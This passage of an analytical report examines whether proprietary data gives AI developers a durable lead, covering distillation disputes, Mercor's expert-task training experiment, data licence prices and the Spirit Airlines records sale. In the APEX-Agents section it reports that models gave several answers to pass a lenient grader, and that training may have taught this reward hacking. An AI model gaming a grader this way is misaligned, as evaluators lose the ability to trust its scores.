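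Xian's point is a good argument against the claim that Fable explains most of K3's ability, but not against the wider charge. Anthropic says Moonshot had collected 3.4 million exchanges by February, months before Fable was public, and that the later collection was mostly from its Opus models. The September announcement doesn't say that Fable's outputs went into K3. Taboga notes that the February exchanges concerned the skills in which K3 later did best, and that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such material.

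In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By September 30, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

Three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, have called distillation "the core" of the strategy of six Chinese developers. According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of their joint report, the developers have taken billions of tokens since late 2024. A few billion tokens is well under 0.1% of a training set of ten trillion. If the agencies are right, a small amount of the right data can be very valuable, as defenders of exclusive data believe. But the sceptics would also be right that competitors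 can extract some of that value through an ordinary product.

But a strong model from a newcomer doesn't prove distillation. Microsoft AI (2026) says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch without distilling anyone else's model. It reports scores of 97.0% on a 2025 mathematics competition and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and ranks the model among the strongest of its size. Microsoft has far more money and data than most followers, so its success is weak evidence of what Moonshot could have done alone.

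### Making the data instead

A developer that can't buy or distil the data it needs may be able to generate *synthetic data*, which is training material that a program or model produces. To make practice exercises for a bookkeeping model, a program could invent a company, fill its ledger with transactions, and then delete one invoice and enter another twice. Since the program made the errors, it can also list exactly what the model should find. It can produce a million such ledgers for little more than the cost of computing.

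Automatic checks make this kind of practice especially useful, because the model can attempt a task repeatedly without a person marking its work. Barber and Denain describe two such exercises, neither of which requires a bank's private files. In a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, the data service that financial analysts use, a model has to find several companies' growth rates, and a grader compares its figures with the correct ones. In a copy of Excel, the model builds a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares it with a finished example.

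Followers can use these methods as well as leaders can. AI Proem cites the technical report on Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model. The report describes generating practice in multi-step tasks on a large scale and combining it with reinforcement learning.

The limit is how easily the results can be checked. Cai quotes AI researcher Jason Wei's "Verifier's law": the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the result. Wei's conditions include that everyone agrees what a good solution is, that checking takes seconds, and that a developer can check many solutions at once. Matching a ledger to a bank statement meets all of these, but deciding how much of a struggling customer's debt to write off doesn't. Two good accountants may choose different amounts, and the company may not learn for a year whether the customer will pay.

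A developer could ask a second model to judge the write-off, but that model may miss the same things as the first. It would then reward confident mistakes, and more training would make them more common. Invented cases have a similar weakness, because they contain only the problems their author, human or machine, thought to include. A real company's files show what the accountants decided and what happened afterwards. Private records are therefore hard to replace for work like this, and a lead based on them should last longer.

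Developers can narrow this gap without the records. Experts can break a judgement into smaller pass-or-fail rules, as Mercor's accountants did, and a follower can hire experts too. The follower could also have a leader's model do the grading, as Anthropic alleges DeepSeek and Zhipu did with Claude. Both methods can pass on existing knowledge from experts or the stronger model, but they can't show how a decision turned out unless someone supplies the outcome.

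### Where the two cases part

Both sides can agree that models learn things from private records that they can't learn from the public web, but they disagree, mainly, about how much this improves the models. The scaling law treats all tokens alike, so it can't settle the question. A useful test would compare the same model trained with and without a particular private dataset, on work that matters to customers.

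There is a separate dispute about how exclusive the data is. A buyer whose seller promises not to resell for two months gets a much shorter lead than one who owns the only suitable records. Even owning the records gives little lead if another company's records would work as well.

They also differ on how easily a rival could steal the data and how much it would gain. A thief with a full copy would not have to pay or wait for the data, and would get the rare cases that distillation tends to miss. It would still need the computing power and skill to train on the data.

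The last disagreement is about whether the law can protect a data lead. If courts can stop a rival from using stolen data, or make it withdraw a model trained on that data, even an easily copied dataset might support a long lead. If they can't, the holder keeps its advantage only while the data stays secret.

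## How much ability a proprietary dataset adds

The direct way to measure what a dataset adds is to train a model on it and compare that model with a copy that wasn't trained on it. Mercor did this in 2026 with its own expert data and found a large gain, though cheaper data might have produced part of it.

### Mercor's experiment

In *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), Mercor describes using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training used 1,928 tasks that experts had prepared in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Before and after training, Mercor tested the model on APEX-Agents, a set of 480 separate tasks from the same three professions. The share it completed on the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, or from about 77 tasks to about 131.

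Each task in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) takes place in a "world", the files and software of a simulated company. Teams of professionals acted out a project for five to ten days, producing an average of 166 files, including emails, spreadsheets and slides. In one task, the model must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio using the share price from a valuation spreadsheet and the earnings from the annual accounts. A second model grades the answer on about four pass-or-fail criteria, and the attempt succeeds only if it meets all of them.

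With 480 tasks, luck can't easily explain a gain of 11 points. If the tasks were independent, the standard error of a success rate p on n tasks would be

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is 1.7 points for the score before training and 2.0 for the score after it, so the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 6 to 16 points.

But the tasks aren't independent, because they share only 33 worlds, averaging 14.5 tasks each. A model that misreads one company's filing system may fail several tasks for the same reason. If each world has m tasks whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Even a modest ρ of 0.1 would widen the interval to about 3 to 19 points. Comparing the same tasks before and after training, and averaging several runs, would narrow it. So the data almost certainly helped on this test, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

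The grader also checked only whether the right answer appeared somewhere in a response, so giving several answers raised a model's score. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that in July they caught models doing this on questions that had only one answer. Mercor published the Qwen result on the old test and released a corrected test a week later. If the grading in training had the same flaw, Qwen may have learned to give several answers too, which would be reward hacking.

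In an earlier Mercor experiment, described in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents*, Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) found that a different model's final answers were three times as long after training. They considered this a moderate increase and thought it showed that the model wasn't just hedging, partly because the untrained model had often replied only that it couldn't find the files. That explanation is reasonable, but a score on the corrected test would be better evidence.

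### What the training taught

None of the training worlds or prompts appear in the test, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But Mercor designed both sets, for the same professions and with the same kind of task. The test is a fair measure of whether the training worked, but weaker evidence of how the model would do in a bank whose files and habits are nothing like Mercor's.

Much of what the models learned seems to have been basic habits for doing office work. In the February run, the start-up Applied Compute trained GLM-4.7, an open model from Zhipu, on almost 2,000 of Mercor's tasks. Before training, GLM-4.7 ran code in 19% of its attempts, often failed to open the right documents, and sometimes kept repeating a broken command. Afterwards, it ran code in 98% of attempts, and its average number of steps fell from 72 to 43. A rival could probably teach these habits in any simulated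 office, including one full of machine-written documents.

Other changes look more like professional judgement. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes a task about whether a company's payments to its shareholders complied with American tax law. The untrained model took the documents at face value and wrote a polished memo saying the company was broadly compliant. The trained model read the relevant sections of the tax code, checked the payments with a program, and found one shareholder had received too much. An accountant would see the same difference between a careless trainee and a good one. However, this is a single example chosen by Mercor.

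Mercor first tried its methods on a smaller Qwen model and raised the model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training. It did this by adding a few prompts and fixing faults in the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its files and tools. For instance, the slideshow tool had returned nothing even when it worked. Mercor estimates that these changes raised the score about as much as one full pass through the training tasks with the faulty harness. A developer with mediocre data and a well-engineered harness might therefore do as well as one with better data and a bad harness.

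Mercor concludes that the data mattered more than its choice of algorithm, because the best single change to the algorithm added 3.9 points while the training as a whole added 10 to 12. That comparison isn't fair, because the larger gain also depends on the algorithm and a great deal of computing power. To isolate the effect of the expert data, Mercor would have needed to train another copy of the model for just as long on cheaper tasks. Without that copy, the gain only shows how training on expert tasks compares with no further training. A developer deciding whether to pay for expert data needs to know how much better it is than the next-best material.

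It is also unclear how the gain grows with the amount of data. In January, Applied Compute trained GLM-4.6 on 874 tasks and nearly doubled its score from 3.8%. Foody and colleagues saw nearly linear improvement during training and inferred that more tasks would bring further gains. The February run used more than twice as many tasks and got a much better result, but it also started from a newer model, and the scores before and after training came from different harnesses. A clean test would be to train the same model on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tasks and keep everything else the same.

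### What a general gain would look like

If expert data makes a model better at work in general, the model should also improve on tests written by others, in fields where it had no extra practice. When Mercor replaced the harness with a very different one, the trained models kept most of their gain on APEX-Agents. They also improved on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks that a model does by typing commands. Their scores on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, two sets of hard academic questions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

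This pattern fits a model that has become better at using tools without knowing much more. The smaller model carried over more of its gain. Mercor says this is because it had come to rely on writing code, which is useful for almost any task.

An index that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), would provide a broader check. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* gives the hosted version of Mercor's starting model an ECI score of 147, compared with 173 for the best model. If training on Mercor's tasks had raised Qwen's ECI score by even a few points, that would be much stronger evidence of a general gain than 11 points on Mercor's own test.

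The ability a model gains from a proprietary dataset may not carry over to other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that most measures of ability started rising faster around the time developers turned to reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning. WeirdML, a test of unusual programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no such acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on that kind of work. If so, training helps most with tasks similar to those in the training data, and a dataset of banking tasks may do little to improve a model's nursing work.

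For most jobs, it would be hard to measure how much ability a proprietary dataset adds, because existing tests barely cover the work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches the questions in 29 tests to an official list of American occupations. Only 208 of the 923 occupations have a task covered by at least five test questions, and about 90% of working hours go on tasks with little or no coverage. The tests cover lawyers well but hardly cover legal secretaries or court clerks. Mercor, which also sells tests, calls the results provisional. It left out tests that the best models have already mastered and limited the number of tests in each field, which makes coverage look thinner than it is. Even so, someone who buys a dataset of court clerks' work would probably have to build a test to find out whether it had improved their model.

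### An analyst's judgement on Surge AI

Claims about the effect of data often rest on much less evidence than Mercor's experiment provides. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays one such claim from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. SemiAnalysis believes that the vendor Surge AI sold RL environments to Moonshot and Zhipu, and that these played a major role in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

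EconoTimes quotes no measurement to support this claim. It is an informed opinion, and analysts who talk to buyers and sellers may know things that aren't public. To measure the environments' effect, Moonshot would have to train a second copy of Kimi K2 Thinking without them, and a developer has little reason to pay for that or to publish the result.

APEX-Agents provides a rough check. In January, Kimi K2 Thinking completed 4.0% of the APEX-Agents tasks and GLM-4.6 completed 3.8%, while the best model completed 24.0%. These scores suggest that whatever the two models had learned from Surge AI's environments hadn't made them good at banking, consulting or law. They don't refute SemiAnalysis, because the environments may have been for programming or something else.

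### Specialists that general models caught up with

BloombergGPT is the best-known attempt to use a private archive to build a better model. The financial data company Bloomberg trained the 50-billion-weight model in 2023 on about 700 billion tokens, half of them from financial documents it had gathered over four decades. The model averaged 62.5 points out of 100 on five public financial tests. The best of three open general models averaged 54.4, despite being more than three times as large. The archive, or the specialisation it allowed, therefore seems to have given Bloomberg a worthwhile advantage over open models of the period.

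But OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before Bloomberg announced its model. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and JPMorgan tried GPT-4 on several of the same tests. One test requires a chain of calculations from a company's financial report. BloombergGPT had scored 43% on it, and GPT-4 scored about 76%.

GPT-4 was almost certainly a far larger model, and its training data may have included some of these public questions. The comparison shows that a developer with much more computing power could outperform Bloomberg without its archive, but it doesn't show that the archive was worthless. GPT-4 might have done even better if OpenAI had also trained it on Bloomberg's documents.

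In 2024, a team from Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins made a more direct comparison in medicine, testing seven medical language models, each against the general model it was built from. When the models saw three worked examples first, the medical version was clearly better in only 12% of comparisons and worse in 38%, with no clear difference in about half. The medical models' developers had mostly used published medical text, which the general models had probably seen already, so we can infer little from this about the value of private hospital records. But it does show that extra training data from the right field can add nothing.

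Protein design is the current example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 24, 2026) reported that general models could design new proteins through reasoning and ordinary code, a task previously done by specialised biology models. A partner company made the proteins and tested whether they attached to their targets. The table combines figures from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) and oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

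| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Small proteins that attach to a target, tested in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in its original paper) |
| Designing a protein around a fixed feature, on a computer | 43.7% (unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall shape, on a computer | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
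| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein, on a computer | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The laboratory result is the most important and also the weakest for OpenAI. Of 322 designs, 35 (11%) attached to their targets, and 26 of those 35 were for two of the five targets. The 19% for RFdiffusion comes from another experiment, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Specialised models also helped GPT-6.2 by supplying the proteins' sequences and choosing which candidates to test. oaoage includes OpenAI's caution that the models may have memorised some of the computer tests.

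General models may have used specialised data to achieve this. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, an earlier protein model trained on sequences with added evolutionary and functional information. If GPT-6 was trained on similar material, the result shows that one large model can learn from a specialist's data along with everything else. That would weaken the case for specialised models, but their data would still be just as useful.

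### Experiments that vary the data

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, measures the effects of data and model design separately. It takes a typical public model design and a typical public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trains small models using the combinations. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design cut it by a factor of 3.7.

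This is good evidence that data quality matters in pretraining, at least for small models. It's weaker evidence that private data gives an advantage, because nearly all the text collections were public web pages, the gains came mostly from better collection and filtering, and a rival could download the same collections. According to the article, filtering may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good, and many design improvements help only in large models.

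Models trained on The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, court opinions and patents, did worse on tests than models trained on an older collection of ordinary web pages. The article attributes this to the tests, which were mostly multiple-choice questions in plain English and gave little credit for specialist knowledge. A law firm's test might have reversed the ranking. The value of a dataset therefore depends heavily on what the tester measures, and a vendor who chooses the test has a lot of influence over the result.

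A 2025 robotics experiment directly tested whether other people's data can replace one's own. Physical Intelligence trained versions of its household robot model π0.5 on recordings from different numbers of homes, then had robots tidy homes that weren't among them. With recordings from about 100 homes, the model did roughly as well as a version trained on data from the test homes. If the same is true of offices, a developer that can't get one bank's records could make up for it with records from many others. It may not be, since banks keep more information secret than households do.

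### Faster progress in pretraining

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that could have been used to determine how much of its recent progress came from data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted lines to the figures for 13 models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

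A line fitted to losses and release dates can't separate the effect of data from that of methods or computing power, since all three lower the loss. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an explanation that has little to do with new data. gw suggests that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger base models, then in early 2026 fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power it already had. The timing fits, but gw presents this only as a baseline that other explanations have to improve on.

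The older part of the curve is more informative about expert data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

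A developer can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss because, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the loss describes the model before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning uses most of the expert data, but it also uses automatic checkers and a great deal of computing power, so the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 doesn't show how much any private dataset contributed.

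The loss began falling much faster in 2026, but general indexes of ability didn't show a matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which might hide the change. If general measures of progress are this hard to relate to each other, nobody should expect a score on one vendor's test to convert exactly to another measure.

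### From points to months

The obvious way to turn a gain into a lead is to divide it by the speed at which rivals improve:

months of lead = points gained ÷ points that rivals gain per month

On APEX-Agents, the best general model scored 24.0% in January 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% in September. That is a gain of about 6 points a month, so Mercor's 11 points would equal about two months of progress. But the September score comes from the corrected test, whose clearer tasks raised scores. If half of the rise came from the new test, real progress was about 3 points a month, and the 11 points would equal almost four months. The uncertainty in Mercor's result widens this range further.

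Newer scores suggest a gain of similar size. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* puts Fable 5.2 at 80.1%, 11.5 points above Fable 5.1. By this rough comparison, Mercor's tasks raised Qwen's score about as much as one new version raised a leading model's.

The same method works with a general index. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong comment, dprkay (2026) interprets a gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points on a METR graph of Anthropic's models as three weeks of progress, because the trend is 29 points a year. At that rate, a dataset would have to add about 2.4 points to be worth a month of progress. Few vendors publish the figures needed to check whether theirs does.

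These conversions all treat every percentage point as equal, but the tasks that take a model from 16% to 27% are probably easier than those that take it from 70% to 81%. The rivals' pace is also a poor measure of progress without private data, because the rivals are buying it too.

A rival may also be able to catch up faster by buying the same data, because Mercor sold the 1,928 tasks in this experiment "off the shelf". This would take only as long as signing a contract and training on the tasks, however many points they added. A rival that had to find the experts and write the tasks from scratch might need much longer than two months, even if general models improved faster in the meantime.

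Mercor's published gains all come from open models that were well behind the leaders. Qwen failed 84% of the test before training, while the best general model now fails only about 16% of the corrected version. The same tasks might add almost nothing to that model, which may already have the habits that Qwen and GLM had to learn. A dataset made for the remaining failures might add only a few points and still be worth more to a customer who wants the model to work unsupervised.

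## What money can buy: licences, expert work and company records

Mercor sold the tasks from its experiment off the shelf, so any developer could pay to train on them. Under most licences for training data, the seller likewise keeps the data and charges several customers to use it. A developer that wants to be the only customer has to cover the fees the seller would have earned from the others.

### Buyers and prices

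Most buyers and sellers keep their prices secret. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 public deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* and found prices for only 16, worth about $677 million in all. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 deals, Google in six, and the AI search company Perplexity in three. News was the most common material, followed by images, academic work and posts by website users. Only six deals gave a share of the revenue to the people who created the material.

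Oderinwale and Kazlauskas surveyed 78 deals made from 2020 to 2025 and distinguished five ways of pricing data. Some sellers charge by the item. HarperCollins licensed non-fiction books to Microsoft at $5,000 each, with half going to the author, and people with unpublished video get $1 to $4 a minute. Owners of large collections usually charge a fixed fee for access over a period. Companies such as Scale AI charge for labelling or cleaning data, and Mercor charges for creating new data. Some collections are free because governments or volunteers support them, which limits what anyone can charge for similar data.

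These are some of the largest licences with published prices, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report them:

| Deal | Price | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp's newspapers, to OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years | Yes |
| Tempus's anonymised patient and genetic records | $200 million for three years | No |
| Reddit's posts and comments, to Google | About $60 million a year | No |
| Shutterstock's images and video, to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple | $25–30 million per deal | No |
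| The New York Times, to Amazon | $20–25 million a year | No |
| Dotdash Meredith's magazines, to OpenAI | At least $16 million a year | No |

*Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*, a larger collection from the same research group, Open Data Labs, adds a 2025 deal between the academic publisher Wiley and Amazon, which it values at $100–150 million. That figure needs checking, because the list contains some clear mistakes. For example, it values Microsoft's deal with the publisher Taylor & Francis at $450 million a year, which is actually the figure for Mercor's revenue. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas value the Taylor & Francis deal at about $10 million.

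Exclusive deals are rare. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give detailed terms for 24 major deals and mark only three as exclusive. One is News Corp's licence, and the other two are purchases of all or a large part of a business. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Salesforce paid about $8 billion for the data-management company Informatica. Few contracts are public, so exclusive licences may be more common than they appear.

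Buying a stake in a vendor may not keep rivals from getting similar data. After Meta bought a stake in Scale AI, Google and OpenAI moved work to other vendors, which could hire the same kinds of experts.

### What a licence allows

A licence has to state what the customer may do with the material. A *training right* lets the customer use it to adjust a model's weights. A *display right* lets an AI product look up an article when a user asks a question, and quote or summarise it in the answer. An article used this way is grounding data and does not change the weights. A publisher can sell either right without the other.

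Publishers' deals seem to have moved from training towards display. Open Data Labs gives a purpose for 32 of the deals it lists. Seven are for training, all of them for Shutterstock's images and video. Of the 25 deals with publishers, 24 are for display and one is for both training and display. However, Perplexity was the buyer in 18 of the 24, and a search company would mainly want display rights. Some publishers' deals still include training rights, such as Amazon's 2025 deal with The New York Times, which covers both uses.

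This shift makes deals with publishers less useful for gaining a lead in ability. Display rights can make a product's answers more accurate and up to date, but only while the contract lasts.

A training licence can also restrict how a model is trained and what it can output. Microsoft's licence from HarperCollins lasts three years, covers only books whose authors agree to take part, and limits how much of a book's exact wording the model may reproduce. Wiley allowed the use of some of its material only in a controlled environment.

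A model keeps what it learned after the licence ends, so the contract needs separate rules for the files and the models. It might let the developer keep selling models trained during the licence but not train new ones on the data. A developer with three years of access could then benefit from it indefinitely. A stricter contract could require the developer to withdraw the models or retrain them without the data, which would be expensive enough to deter many buyers.

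The same distinction affects exclusivity. Suppose a developer has sole use of an archive for two years and may keep the models it trains during that time. When the two years are up, the owner can license the archive to a rival, which can then train its own models on the same material.

Buyers also want a *warranty*, the seller's promise that certain facts are true, for example that it owns the data or has permission to license it. This promise matters because licence information can be missing or wrong. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% lacked licence information and more than half of the licences given contained errors.

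If the promise turns out to be false, an *indemnity* requires the seller to cover the buyer's losses, including the cost of a lawsuit. But an indemnity is worth only as much as the seller can pay. A small vendor whose contractor had copied an employer's files could hardly compensate a developer that had to withdraw a model.

### Paying experts to write new data

A developer that can't license suitable records can commission new material. Its researchers typically start from a weakness in their model. For example, they might tell a vendor that the model handles unpaid customer bills badly, and specify which software the model should use and how hard the tasks should be. The vendor then recruits accountants and gives them instructions and a sample task.

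Each accountant writes the request, the files, the reference answer and the pass-or-fail grading rules. For example, one rule might require the model to write off a bankrupt customer's bill, and another to leave a disputed bill open.

A second accountant attempts the task using only the request and the files. If the two accountants reach different answers, the request may be ambiguous or a rule may be wrong. The vendor also has models try the task several times to check that it is neither too easy nor too hard, and compares the automatic grader's marks with an expert's for the same answers.

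According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, vendors usually price expert work as consultants do, charging for the experts' hours and adding a fee for organising the work and checking the results. OpenAI's $150 an hour for former bankers is at the high end. Mercor put its experts' average pay at about $85 an hour in October 2025.

If each of the 1,928 tasks in Mercor's experiment took ten hours to write and three to review, the total pay would be about $2.1 million at $85 an hour, or $3.8 million at $150. The hours are a guess, and the estimate leaves out recruitment, software and the vendor's profit. Even if the true cost was several times higher, a well-funded rival could afford it. The rival would probably find it harder to know which tasks are worth commissioning.

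The industry has grown quickly. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put Mercor's annualised revenue at about $450 million in September 2025, when it was discussing a valuation of $10 billion. By July 2026 it was seeking one of $20 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*. The same article reports that Google was in talks to pay $1.5 billion, or about $43 million per employee, for a 35-person start-up that builds coding environments. Anthropic has discussed spending up to $1 billion on RL environments, according to Gizmodo.

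Estimates of total spending are much less reliable. Brokers trying to get companies to sell their files have told them that AI developers spend more than $45 billion on private data, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). That is about 100 times Mercor's annual rate in 2025. The brokers profit when companies believe the market is large, so the real figure could be far lower.

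### Old emails, chats and tickets

In 2026, developers and vendors also began buying ordinary companies' internal records on a larger scale. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news service, gives an example of what a model can learn from these records. The example starts with a support ticket about an employee who can't log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause in the office chat, explain the solution in an email, and save the fix in the code library. A model trained on all four records can learn how the engineers got from the complaint to the repair.

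Many of the sellers are start-ups that are closing down. Keelan Miskell got about $25,000 for the code of a failed cryptocurrency company and expected around $15,000 more for its chats and documents, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). The broker, SimpleClosure, had handled more than 150 such deals by October 2026 and expected them to bring start-ups over $10 million by the end of the year. These figures suggest that a typical deal is worth tens of thousands of dollars. The video-captioning company cielo24 received more, "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for 13 years of messages, tickets and emails, according to a Forbes article quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*.

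Companies that are still in business, or have just found a buyer, get higher offers. Eight days after the start-up Warmly announced its sale to the software company HubSpot, Mercor offered Warmly up to $300,000 for its chats, code history, files and meeting transcripts. 财联社 reports that Warmly's founder refused this and several similar approaches. In pitches that WIRED reviewed in November, brokers mentioned one-off fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million and, in one email, a possible $2 million. Some of these offers may have been bait. Completed sales are better evidence of prices, but companies rarely publish the details.

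Even so, the trade is growing. Protege, a broker that helps companies sell data, said its transactions had risen from $30 million in 2025 to at least $100 million so far in 2026 (Financial News, 2026).

The volume of such records is a poor measure of their value. Nick Heiner, who leads training-environment work at the vendor Surge AI, told MIT Technology Review that one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars together, if its conversations are varied and detailed. A buyer can't easily judge this without reading the messages. Newsroom America also notes that no company has published a test comparing models trained on real records with models trained on alternatives. So buyers may know that the records help, but outsiders can't tell whether they help more than expert tasks that cost the same.

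Buyers don't always ask for sole use. In June 2026, Google invited some developers of popular Android apps to sell it their code, including abandoned projects. The offer was explicitly non-exclusive, and the developers would keep all their rights, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). Google had little reason to pay extra to keep one app's code from its rivals when thousands of other developers could supply similar code.

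### The Spirit Airlines auction

The largest known sale of company records is unusually well documented because it went through a bankruptcy court. Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, stopped flying in May 2026. In August, Google won an auction for Spirit's internal data with a bid of $10 million, and Mercor was the runner-up at $7.5 million (Bomey, 2026, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*).

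According to PPC Land (2026), Google bought 100 million emails, 500 million chat records, 667,563 support tickets, and about 30 million lines of code with the history of every change from Spirit. It also bought payroll records, board presentations, and marked-up contract drafts. A court filing in November gave much higher figures of about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million chat items, according to SmarterArticles. Spirit excluded passenger profiles and customer call recordings from the sale.

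Google got nearly exclusive access to Spirit's data. The contract lets Spirit keep copies only to close the business or obey the law. Spirit can't sell the data to anyone else, except for a customer list that it may sell to travel and hospitality companies. Google may pass the data on to others if they accept the same privacy conditions.

Google got much less protection against defects. Spirit promised only that it owned the assets and had authority to sell them, and those promises ended when the sale closed. Google took the data "as is" and gave up claims over its accuracy or infringement of other people's rights. An indemnity from a bankrupt airline would have been of little use, since the airline would soon have no money to pay it.

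Some observers thought the price was low. Trent Krupp, commenting on X, guessed that the data might be worth three to five times what Google paid and said Mercor should have bought it to resell to several developers, according to PPC Land. But Mercor knows that market well and bid only $7.5 million for the data in the form Google bought. Apparently no developer except Google thought sole use of an entire airline's records was worth more than $10 million. Bidders may also have offered less because they expected a legal fight.

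### Why removing names isn't enough

The contract required a third party to *de-identify* the records (remove or change details that could reveal who a person is) before Google received them. Google would choose or approve that third party, pay it, and comment on its methods.

The process also had to preserve the links between records. If the third party replaced an employee's name with a code, it would have to use the same code in that person's emails, support tickets, software changes and pay records. A model couldn't learn how a complaint led to a repair without those links, but they also let anyone who works out the employee's identity from one record find all the others.

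Identifying an employee can take very few clues. The sale covered 175,658 employee records going back to August 1986, or about 12 for every day since then. If a record kept the person's hire date, a job title and home airport would often be enough to identify them. Many people publish those facts on LinkedIn. The third party could remove or alter the dates, but that would also remove information about the order of events.

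Messages are also hard to anonymise because they contain details of people's lives. An email about covering a colleague's shifts after a car accident can identify the colleague to anyone who knew about the accident, even with every name removed. A program can find and replace names fairly easily, but it can't list every combination of facts that somebody might recognise.

In October, 121 members of Congress warned Google and Spirit in a letter that removing names and email addresses doesn't necessarily make data anonymous, and that ordinary safeguards might fail against modern AI (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*). A model can compare small clues across millions of messages, which would once have taken investigators years.

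PPC Land also quotes a privacy lawyer, Alan Chapell, who noticed that Google was making the opposite argument in competition cases, where it resisted sharing search data with rivals. According to Chapell, Google had in effect said that truly anonymising such data was all but impossible. Google had a commercial interest in both positions, and search queries differ from office emails, but the technical problem is much the same.

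Fortune (2026) reported that the flight attendants' union objected that the contract's privacy terms were written for consumers, although most of the sensitive data concerned employees. The privacy group EPIC also filed a brief against the sale. Google then agreed to leave out health records, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary records and identity documents. It also agreed to let an independent assessor, chosen jointly with the union, review the de-identified data. The union withdrew its objection, and the judge approved the sale on November 17, according to Smalley's *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (2026).

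These changes reduce the harm if someone identifies an employee, and the assessor may catch careless work. Google also promised not to try to identify anyone, but that promise wouldn't bind someone who stole the data. Each additional copy gives someone else a chance to identify employees by combining details in the records.

De-identification also protects people rather than companies. Spirit's contracts and merger papers may contain its suppliers' prices or its partners' plans, and removing employees' names leaves that information in place. A company that sells its records may therefore be selling information it promised other companies it would keep secret.

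Privacy work can also lower the value of the data. Mercor offered more for Spirit's records if it could do the de-identification itself. The Next Web puts the offer at $7 million, while a banker's statement to the court, quoted by Airways, puts it at $10 million. Mercor may have expected its own tools to be cheaper, or expected another firm to remove details that Mercor wanted for training.

### When exclusivity pays

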